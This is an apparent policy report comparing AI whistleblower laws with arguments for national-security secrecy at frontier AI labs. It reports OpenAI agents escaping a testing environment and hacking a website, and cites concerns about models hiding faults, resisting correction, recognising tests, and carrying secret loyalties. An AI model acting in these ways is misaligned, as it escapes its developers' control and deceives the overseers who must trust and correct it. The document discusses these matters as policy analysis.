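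Early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, board members and every employee. Legislators cut the list between September 2 and 5, 2025, weeks before the governor signed the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies had pressed the bill's author, Scott Wiener, about insiders who might reveal proprietary information. Encode took the concern about trade secrets seriously and feared that protecting too many people would lead more of them to use the law unfairly against companies. But the bill covered reports to officials and people inside the company, so protecting more workers would not have given any of them a right to publish a trade secret.

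The act's exclusion for lawful federal activity also limits its whistleblower protections, so it does not protect an engineer who warns that a lawful military use of a model could accidentally kill hundreds of people. Luskin compares this to the atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful but harmed people's health. State protection is missing here even if nothing about the federal activity is classified.

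### Who may receive a report under SB 53

A covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger has protection only if the report goes to one of four recipients:

- the attorney general;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions do not cover disclosures to the public, journalists, researchers at other companies or private safety organizations. An employee who posts evidence of a catastrophic danger online has no protection under these provisions, even if the evidence is accurate and the company has ignored the same warning for months. This is the largest difference between SB 53 and the 2024 letter, whose signatories wanted a way to go public if every other channel had failed.

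Luskin notes that the act does not say whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, or whether "the attorney general" means California's or the country's. The act's list omits the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. An employee can still safely tell that office about a violation of law, because the older California statute protects reports to any government agency. If the employee wants to warn of a danger that breaks no law, the attorney general is the safer choice.

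Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel through which covered employees can report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and response. At least every quarter, it must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This partly meets the second principle of the 2024 letter, because reports reach the board, but they do not have to go to the independent organization that the signatories had also asked for.

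Employees can use the channel as long as they act in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report, which is a stricter test. According to LawAI, if an employee sends in an honest but thinly supported concern and the company works out who sent it, the employee could have no claim under the act.

### How an employee would prove retaliation

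Companies rarely admit that they dismissed someone for speaking up. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure had nothing to do with the issues she had raised. Outsiders have no good way to tell who is right, and a jury might also find it difficult.

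California law shifts the burden of proof to the company once an employee shows that her protected report probably contributed to its decision against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have made the same decision for legitimate, independent reasons without the report. A court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order.

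The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A $10,000 fine is 0.002 percent of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, the threshold for counting as large. The threat of a private lawsuit probably matters more. LawAI expects an employee who wins to receive damages, but Luskin objects that the act does not specify back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and predicts litigation over what a court may award. Luskin also says that SB 53 permits agreements that send disputes to private arbitration, where the public may never hear of them.

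The act forbids contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected report. The San Francisco Public Press observes that the act does not mention companies taking back equity, which is the threat Kokotajlo faced. Taking back equity to punish a protected report would probably still be retaliation, but the employee would have to argue that it was.

### New York's older labor law

New York's RAISE Act has no comparable whistleblower section. Its sponsors rely on the state's general labor law, which covers all industries and protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". That law has no 50-death threshold, and serious danger to one person can be enough. LawAI says it also covers contractors.

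New York therefore protects more people than California does, and for more kinds of warning, through a law that was not written specifically for AI. The law does not protect leaks to newspapers, because the outside recipients it names are public bodies such as agencies, courts and legislatures. Its practical reach is also limited, because state employment laws mostly protect people who work in the state, and several of the largest US developers have their headquarters in California.

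### What the federal bill would add

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would apply across the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on May 15, 2025, with three Democrats and two other Republicans. It would cover current and former employees and contractors of any employer in commerce, not just frontier developers.

The bill protects reports of "AI violations" and "AI security vulnerabilities". An AI violation is either a breach of federal law related to AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. In both cases, the person reporting only has to reasonably believe that the problem exists.

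The clause on security vulnerabilities in S. 1792 would serve the same purpose as a secrecy policy, by helping people who want to protect a national lead. As the first section described, Leopold Aschenbrenner accused American labs of all but handing their secrets to China. An engineer who shares that fear may have trouble using SB 53, because weak security for model weights is neither illegal in itself nor clearly a catastrophic risk. S. 1792 would protect the engineer's report to a federal agency.

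The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the attorney general, any member or committee of Congress, and people inside the company who can deal with the problem. It does not protect public disclosure. An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could take the case to a jury in federal court if the secretary had not decided within 180 days. If the employee wins, the remedies must include the old job at the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that covers legal costs.

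No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not use an arbitration agreement to keep the employee out of court. These rules would prevent agreements like those OpenAI once used from restricting reports to the government, but they would not affect a promise not to criticize the company in a newspaper.

S. 1792 has no clause on classified information. It protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, so an employee who gave classified material to an official without a clearance would probably have no claim.

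Luskin supports the bill but wants it to cover reports that a company has ignored its own safety procedures. SB 53 already covers such reports when they concern a large developer's published plans, so each law would cover cases that the other does not.

| | California's general law | SB 53's rule on dangers | New York's labor law | S. 1792 (not enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Employees | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors |
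| Subject | Violations of law | Dangers from a catastrophic risk | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers | Violations of federal law, substantial and specific dangers, weak security |
| Outside recipients | Government and law enforcement agencies | The attorney general or a federal authority | Public bodies | Regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general, Congress |
| Public or press | No | No | No | No |

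Congress has not passed the bill. In July 2026 it was still with the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, where it was sent the day it was introduced, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

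### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

News broke on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had let in to examine it. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company has not published the details. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety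 team members*, 2026). OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

The researchers give a different account. Korbak says the company told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of reading an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

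Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve "monitorability", people's ability to detect misbehavior by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. According to the joint letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. Korbak and colleagues also deny leaking to The Information, which published an article on September 1 about security concerns over a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. They say the article damaged their work.

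The two accounts are partly compatible. Korbak could have been doing his job and still have told METR more than a policy allowed, especially if OpenAI was writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, as the letter says. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the text of the policies and the messages.

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said that it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers". No court has ruled on whether these employees legally count as whistleblowers, so the analysis below is based on SB 53's wording.

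Korbak and Balesni were very likely covered employees, since investigating a loss of control and testing models for misalignment are close to the center of the definition. Wang probably was too, as she had helped lead work on safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. But sharing information with METR would fall outside SB 53's list of recipients, even if the information showed a catastrophic danger. METR is a private nonprofit, not the attorney general or a federal authority. It had no authority over Korbak, and its staff are not OpenAI employees. The staff of other AI companies, whom Balesni's work involved, are not on the list either.

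*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who reached a similar conclusion before the researchers had given their side. He said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organizations, and that the law probably shouldn't protect them. S. 1792 would not have changed the result, because its list also omits private evaluators.

There is a reasonable case for Bullock's view. If employees could lawfully give confidential material to any group that called itself a safety organization, a company could not control who held its secrets, and a foreign intelligence service could set up such a group. But OpenAI, not Korbak, had brought METR in. A narrower rule could protect good-faith communication with an evaluator the company has already engaged, and would expose much less confidential material. It would also be closer to the 2024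 letter's request for access to an independent organization with relevant expertise.

The researchers might have better arguments than those based on the METR disclosures. The letter says that Balesni discussed his cross-company work with board members and senior executives. If he also told them that less monitorable models posed a specific and substantial danger, and if this contributed to his dismissal, SB 53 would apply, because it covers disclosures to people with authority over the employee. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired him anyway. None of the three researchers has publicly said that such a warning contributed to their dismissal. Luskin also mentions an older rule of California case law that lets employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy.

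If neither argument works, the burden of proof never shifts to OpenAI. California employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, so OpenAI may never have to produce its evidence.

The researchers could have told the state attorney general the same facts with far more protection. Rob Bonta's office was already investigating the Hugging Face attack, and in November it sued. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped the testing environment. California's general whistleblower law protects an employee who gives Bonta's investigators evidence of a suspected violation. But the investigators may not understand the evidence as well as METR would. LawAI warns that the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services both need more specialist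 knowledge to evaluate catastrophic risks.

Korbak and his colleagues fear that the dismissals will frighten the remaining staff. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations, and to keep its September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. That promise makes the gap in the law more important, because as companies share more safety work with outside evaluators, more of their staff's ordinary conversations will be with those evaluators, and the law does not protect disclosures to them.

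### An Anthropic researcher's public resignation

Three weeks before the OpenAI dismissals became public, Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic after four months and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he gave up his equity. Shares at technology companies commonly vest only after a year, so this doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic punished him. Several people who still worked at Anthropic then publicly agreed with him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" By contrast, nobody working at OpenAI in 2024 signed their name to a milder letter that year.

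In that post, Coxon reported what AI developers believe and disclosed no test result, document or company secret, so he did not need a whistleblower law to say it. SB 53 gave his colleagues no special protection for agreeing with him on a public website, so they relied on Anthropic to tolerate their doing so.

His post got much more attention in Washington than most whistleblowers' evidence does. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders said that he and Casar would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee. House leaders showed little urgency, and the House was due to meet for only four more days before the November elections.

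On September 14, six days after the post, Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that Senate negotiators were debating whether to require AI companies to show that they take reasonable precautions against harm. Coxon may have added to the pressure on senators, but the summer's incidents at OpenAI had already given them reason to act.

A general warning is also easy to dismiss. The senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Coxon's post contained nothing that the lawmaker could check. Test results or internal messages might have been more persuasive, but a current employee could safely have shared those only with officials or people inside the company.

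## The case for putting national security secrecy first

People who put secrecy first fear that Chinese intelligence already knows too much about what happens inside AI companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner published their best-known argument on June 4, 2024, the same day as "A Right to Warn," a letter signed by employees who thought outsiders knew too little about these companies. Aschenbrenner was a kind of whistleblower himself, having written an internal memo criticizing OpenAI's security. The company later fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information.

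### Three calls for a national effort

Aschenbrenner's "Lock Down the Labs" is a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. According to Fortune (2025), he wanted the series to alert American leaders to AI as the diplomat George Kennan's "Long Telegram" had alerted them to the Soviet Union. He now runs a hedge fund, and in a letter to investors on November 24, 2026, he argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that 2027 could bring roughly three years of progress (Faisal, *AI Is Now Building Itself*, 2026). His fund has profited from the AI boom, so he has a financial interest in that forecast.

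The second call came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on how trade with China affects security. On November 19, 2024, according to MeriTalk, the commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every mental task. USCC's *Recommendations* asks for multiyear government contracts with AI and data center companies and a high defense priority rating, which moves a project's orders ahead of other customers'.

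The recommendation does not mention secrecy, despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project. The commission came closest in a separate proposal to bar China-based investors from board seats and inside information at American technology startups. Its later reports have emphasized other issues. In 2025 it called for a quantum technology initiative, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). In November 2026 it proposed security reviews of Chinese AI models in sensitive uses and more disclosure of where models come from, Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) reported.

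The most detailed version of the argument is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, April 2025), which examines how the government could build and protect superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 people over a year, including AI researchers and former intelligence officers. They kept most sources anonymous and blacked out many passages for security, so readers cannot check much of the evidence.

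### Advanced AI could decide the balance of power

Aschenbrenner expects AI to automate AI research. Each generation of models would then help build the next, and a country that reached that point a few months before its rivals could gain a decisive military advantage.

He also presents secrecy as a safety measure. The United States could stop for six months to make sure a dangerous system was under control if it had a lead of one or two years, but if the lead were only one or two months, both it and China would have to race. On this view, safety researchers who want more time for testing should want secrets to be better protected.

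In August 2024, Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* objected that the essay's claim of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. That objection is weaker now. In May 2026, Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that most of the essay's forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true, gained support or were on track. By November, experts were saying that superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027, according to Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026).

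However, fast progress does not prove that the leading country will win. The commission's own research paper, *Two Loops* (USCC, 2026), argues that China could build an advantage by using open models throughout its factories and collecting the data they generate, with less need for the most advanced chips. If so, guarding the best American laboratories would protect only part of the lead. But Aschenbrenner's premise suggests that once AI can improve itself, the best model could soon outweigh any advantage in factories. The disagreement is about how quickly self-improvement would produce benefits outside the laboratory, which nobody has yet observed.

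### Rivals are trying to steal it

Aschenbrenner wants to protect model weights and what he calls algorithmic secrets, the methods that let a developer train a better model with the same computers. He estimated that stealing these methods would help China as much as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. By comparison, he thought US export controls on chips raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs about threefold.

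Algorithmic secrets are also easier to leak. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. The case for secrecy therefore extends beyond computer security to controlling what employees say and to whom.

The essay's main example of theft is the case of a Google engineer whom US prosecutors accused of pasting secret AI code into a note-taking app, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to his own account. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Prajan, 2026) quotes a New Yorker profile that counts Chinese spying on AI companies among the predictions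 that came true.

The case for secrecy is strongest for unreleased models, because a spy could take their weights or methods during development. China can also learn a lot without spies, but only from models it can reach. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data for training Chinese ones. Extraction usually means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Locking down a laboratory would do little to stop a rival from doing this to a model that anyone can use.

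### Companies cannot protect it alone

Aschenbrenner wrote that in 2024 thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checking. He thought Google DeepMind might have the best security in the industry, yet it placed itself at level 0 on a scale where level 4 gives some chance against the most capable states. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable weights. He said that staff had reported the flaws but that nobody fixed them for months. Harris and Harris thought most laboratories had improved somewhat by 2025, but not nearly enough.

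Aschenbrenner argues that companies have little incentive to adopt strict security on their own. If it slows research by 10 percent, a company that adopts it alone may lose to a competitor that doesn't, even though the country would gain if every company accepted the delay. He also cites an unnamed security expert who thought that China could probably steal AGI weights even after a private crash program to secure them, if it made the theft its top priority. Cutting the chance below 10 percent, the expert thought, would more or less require a government project.

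But governments lose secrets too. Aschenbrenner's own list of successful spying includes the theft of 22 million US security clearance files. He admits the government's record is imperfect, but argues that only the government can vet people intensively and threaten leakers with prison. Most of the specialists Harris and Harris consulted on this point, including some in government, doubted that officials could run such a project well day to day. Harris and Harris therefore suggest a partnership in which companies do the research while officials oversee security and control.

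A second worry is that security would slow American research until China caught up. Aschenbrenner replies that keeping 90 percent of the progress is better than keeping none. That comparison overstates the benefit because it assumes that China steals everything now and would steal nothing once security improved. Harris and Harris are more careful, saying that losing the race through burdensome procedures would be as bad as losing it through theft.

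### Treating AI research like weapons designs

Aschenbrenner concludes that, if all this is right, the United States should guard AI secrets as closely as the blueprints of its newest bomber. He cites the atomic bomb as a precedent. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements suggesting that graphite could help sustain a nuclear chain reaction. A German physicist then mismeasured graphite and had no published figure to check the result against. Germany turned to heavy water instead, a mistake that Aschenbrenner says doomed its bomb project.

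Fermi withheld a test result, which is much less than a weapon design. The precedent could therefore justify secrecy for some of the results that developers now summarize in public reports, as well as for weights and code.

Such a regime would change three parts of a researcher's working life.

**Publication.** Developers would not publish important new methods. Aschenbrenner says the leading laboratories had largely stopped doing so by 2024. Harris and Harris welcome the techniques that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published but say that Americans "shouldn't return the favor". They also warn that local government records and Freedom of Information Act requests could reveal sensitive details of a data center.

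**Staff vetting.** Researchers would need something like a security clearance. Aschenbrenner lists regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". Harris and Harris add checks on family and travel, and reviews of personal phones and laptops. These checks would fall heavily on immigrants. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at the leading laboratories were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. Harris and Harris want a way to clear foreign talent. Some witnesses at a congressional hearing on AI espionage in June 2026 cautioned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

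Under national security secrecy, staff would work in sealed rooms on isolated networks, know only their own part of the project and risk prison for leaks. Tomek Korbak could then have discussed the Hugging Face attack with METR only if METR's staff had security clearances and permission to know about it.

Harris and Harris propose an executive order that would let laboratories dismiss people on the basis of background checks without facing wrongful termination lawsuits. This could weaken whistleblower protection, because a company could fire an employee who had reported a danger, cite a failed check and perhaps never have to defend the decision in court. Harris and Harris do not discuss this risk, which an exception for retaliation claims would reduce.

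An obvious weakness of the comparison with weapons is that nobody sells bomber blueprints to the public, while more than a billion people use AI. Harris and Harris answer that a secret project could release the products that are safe to sell. RAND, a research institute, prefers not to commit so early. It argues that the country should spend money now to keep its options open, because nobody knows how the path to superintelligence will go. According to *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), RAND's plan includes better tools for understanding the most advanced systems at home and abroad, which would require developers to share information about those systems.

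### From guarding algorithms to suspending safety reports

These arguments support keeping weights, training methods and some test results secret. Suspending safety reports or employees' right to disclose dangers requires a further argument, which none of the three calls openly makes.

"Lock Down the Labs" mentions neither safety reporting nor whistleblowers. One can infer that its prison threats and monitoring would silence many employees, but Aschenbrenner does not say they should be unable to report a danger. The commission's recommendation does not mention either subject.

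Harris and Harris reject part of the step. They want "explicit whistleblower protections and a duty to report" inside a national project, and direct contact between researchers and the government. They complain that companies filter what officials hear and try to stop staff from talking to officials. But they propose channels only to project leaders and officials, not a right to warn the public.

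A supporter of secrecy could still make a serious argument for suspension. One safety report may reveal little, but an analyst who collects every developer's reports could learn which capabilities are achievable, which company to steal from and where its defenses are weak. The developer chooses what to redact, usually without knowing what Chinese intelligence is looking for. A state office that stores confidential filings also becomes a target, and Aschenbrenner points out that nation-state hackers regularly break into Microsoft. An employee who goes to a journalist may know even less than the developer about which details matter.

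That argument supports better redaction and safer storage more than it supports ending the reports. Federal experts could advise developers on what to remove and help California protect its files. Ending employee disclosure would also hide weak security, the problem that most worries advocates of secrecy. Harris and Harris learned about it from insiders, some of whom they call whistleblowers, and Aschenbrenner criticized it from inside OpenAI. The best reply is that insiders could tell officials with clearances instead. That would be enough if the officials acted on the warning, but if they didn't, employees would have nowhere else to go.

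Officials have already kept one AI danger quiet for months, partly because they feared theft. The private talks that led to the December warning about encryption began in the summer, according to an Axios article that interstice (2026) reposted on the forum LessWrong. The administration asked AI companies to pause their work on the mathematics involved, and some intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. The secrecy concerned a specific discovery, and the article does not mention any suspension of state reporting duties.

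### The business case for one national rulebook

Companies also have a financial reason to want federal law to displace California's and New York's, since complying with one set of rules is cheaper than complying with many. This argument often appears alongside warnings about China, but it is separate from the security argument, which is about the information disclosed under the rules.

If Congress copied SB 53 into federal law and blocked the state versions, companies that want a single rulebook would get one. But people who fear that safety reports help China would gain nothing, because the same reports would still be public. A strict secrecy regime with clearances and isolated data centers might address their concern, but it might also cost companies far more than SB 53 does.

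Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026) argues that the technology industry uses fear of China to escape democratic accountability. That may explain some lobbying, but it doesn't explain the views of Aschenbrenner or of Harris and Harris well, since they accuse the companies of neglecting the national interest and want to impose expensive controls on them. Asking an executive who cites China as a reason to override state law whether they would accept a federal law with the same disclosure duties would help clarify their motive. If they would accept it, they were objecting to the cost of complying with several different state laws.

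## The case for keeping disclosure and whistleblower rights in force

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads a small research nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, risked nearly $2 million rather than promise never to criticize OpenAI. He used to accept part of the case for secrecy because he thought openness about AGI would set off a race, and that someone who cut corners on safety or used AI to seize power would win it. He explains why he changed his mind in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025).

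People who defend disclosure make three separate arguments. A secret project has too few experts to catch its own mistakes, it gives its leaders power that nobody outside can check, and it exposes citizens to risks they never had a chance to accept or refuse.

### The gap between having a capability and announcing it

Kokotajlo guessed that the public typically hears of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He published that guess on April 18, 2025, in a post he had drafted about a year earlier, so it describes the industry of 2024 or early 2025. He predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would try to stay quiet for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown.

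Oscar Delaney adds a commercial reason in his AI Frontiers commentary on unreleased systems. Once a model can do the work of engineers and researchers, its developer may gain more from using it privately than from selling it to competitors. The most capable systems would then be the hardest for outsiders to monitor.

More recent evidence consists of individual examples rather than an average. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), he writes that an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a machine-checked proof. In that case, the public heard about the model's ability before people could use the model.

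A company has much more reason to announce a mathematical triumph early than to announce an escape. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) covered a September 4 Reuters story about OpenAI agents that had hacked a German website in May and turned it into a message board. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. The three to four months between the hack and the story fall within Kokotajlo's range, although the hack was an accident and OpenAI seems not to have known about it for much of that time.

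### Too few people to catch a mistake

Kokotajlo expects that only a few dozen people would be responsible for working out whether a secret AGI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and federal officials would read their reports and decide which worries to dismiss. The White House would hesitate to consult many outside experts because any of them might leak.

He worries most about mistakes that lead a model to hide its own faults or resist correction. Once a model is more capable than its overseers and has wide access to a company's systems, one such mistake could be catastrophic, and he expects hurried development to produce at least a few. He thinks 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would go into finding these mistakes if companies published their safety cases and let outside researchers study their internal models. He gives no calculation for that very wide range.

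In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, an evaluator at METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, describes working with restricted information on a report about the risk of losing control of models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to draft its questions in advance, and each needed an obvious link to that risk, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. Only a small group within METR could see and discuss everything until the companies had decided what to redact, which took months. When the evaluators could talk to more of their peers, many new considerations came up. A friend of the evaluator compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of asking for the blueprints.

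This is useful firsthand evidence that secrecy slows experts down, though it comes from someone whose job is to get more access. More experts will not help much if the evidence they receive is poor. Kokotajlo (2026) warned a Senate subcommittee in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, so their behavior in tests will soon reveal almost nothing about how they will act in new situations. Outsiders who read a summary of such a test would learn no more than the insiders who ran it. His argument is therefore a stronger case for outside access to the models, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires, than for the summaries that both laws require.

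### Power that nobody outside can check

Kokotajlo thinks that if the safety work succeeds and the AI does exactly what its controllers want, the controllers become the danger. They could use superhuman AI to take over the US government. On a smaller scale, they might ask it how to avoid a trial for their earlier reckless decisions. They would also decide in private whom the AI should obey if the company and the government disagreed. Kokotajlo once thought the answer was for good people to build AGI first, but he now expects that even good people would be tempted to abuse it.

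Seizing power has usually required many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. An AI that could do their jobs would make those refusals matter less. Planned Obsolescence describes a related danger, in which a company trains a secret loyalty to itself into models that governments and armies later depend on. Outsiders would have a much better chance of noticing this loyalty if they could see how the company trained the models.

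The state laws offer only limited help. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that evades its developer's control, but does not clearly cover one that obeys a developer with bad intentions. If the developer uses the model only internally, the public may not learn that it exists, because the state receives the risk summaries in confidence. An employee who discovered an illegal plot could report it under California's general whistleblower law, but a hidden loyalty might not be illegal.

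### Risks that citizens never agreed to

Kokotajlo made the argument about consent with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who disagreed with him about SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor to SB 53. In Time's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they point out that every leading AI company says AI policy should be set democratically. But voters cannot debate whether to allow a system if they do not know anyone is building it. Without that information, they might support badly designed laws or do nothing when they should act. If only a company and the top of the government knew about a world-changing system, Ball and Kokotajlo write, the imbalance would be "fundamentally inconsistent with our republican form of government".

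This objection would hold even if the secret project went well, just as a surgeon who operates without asking wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds. Governments can't ask every citizen about every risk, and people elect them partly to make such decisions, including some secret ones. But voters can judge whether officials are using that authority well only if they know roughly what the officials are deciding.

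To give consent, the public needs to know what the most advanced models can do, how likely their developers think a disaster is, and who decides whether to go ahead, but not the code or training methods. A confidential report can help an official make a model safer or restrain a company, but it does not inform the public. The argument from consent is therefore the strongest of the three for publication.

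### Why defenders do not rely on voluntary disclosure

Brad Carson is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that criticized SB 53's lack of systematic checks. Carson (2026) argues in *The people building the most powerful AI* that AI developers should be required to report serious incidents that occur during internal training and testing, as airlines and banks must report theirs, and to preserve the logs. He wants independent auditors to have guaranteed access, because METR and Redwood Research could study the Hugging Face attack only on terms that OpenAI set.

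Kokotajlo told the senators that METR was allowed to investigate only one of several incidents and spent six days on site. He compared this to investigating a worker's death at Jurassic Park without being able to ask about the other dinosaurs that had escaped. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify at the same hearing, according to its chairman, Josh Hawley, quoted in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

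Companies have disclosed a good deal that the law did not require, including the July attack. But a company that chooses to disclose one incident can stay silent about the next, as OpenAI did for weeks about the German website. SB 53 allows this because it defines critical safety incidents so narrowly.

Officials may prefer silence too, as the White House's unpublished testing framework suggests. Kokotajlo argues that the president might shut down a company's secret AGI project if an employee reported it to the White House, but might side with the company if its leaders had already asked him to help keep the technology from China. The employee would then look like a traitor, and the White House could help suppress or discredit the warning. Kokotajlo doubts that any other part of the government could stop the project without the president's approval.

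That is a prediction about incentives, but it explains why defenders of these rights care so much about employees. If the company and the White House both want silence, an employee who has seen the evidence may be the only person left who can tell anyone else.

In Kokotajlo's scenario, the federal authorities that SB 53 lets employees warn want secrecy themselves. The act's ambiguity about which attorney general it means would then matter a great deal, because California's does not answer to the president. Classifying the evidence could block reports to California's attorney general too.

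Kokotajlo wants employees to have more freedom than SB 53 gives them. He suggests that companies encourage staff to post their opinions of the company's safety case, including critical ones, without prior approval. This resembles the 2024 letter's request for a right to warn the public. However, one employee with poor judgment could release dangerous information that hundreds of colleagues had sensibly withheld. That risk is a good reason to protect reports to officials more broadly than posts that contain confidential evidence.

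Fewer people may also be available to act as this last check. Kokotajlo notes that an AGI project would need fewer people than earlier secret projects such as Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China. According to Hobbhahn, Anthropic's Claude now leads 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February 2026. As that share grows, fewer employees may know enough to recognize a problem and report it.

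### Could a warning start a race or help an attacker?

Public warnings show rivals what is possible and might make them work harder, but Kokotajlo argues that rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless. He also expects the Chinese government to learn through spying whatever the American public is told, and notes that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He thinks publishing test scores and safety cases would mostly give China information that it already has or that would not speed it up.

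The argument about spying depends on American security staying weak. If companies adopted the protections that Leopold Aschenbrenner wants, China would learn less from spies and more from a public announcement. Kokotajlo's claim about effort is also hard to test, because a rival that seems to be racing as hard as it can might still find more money and computers after an American breakthrough.

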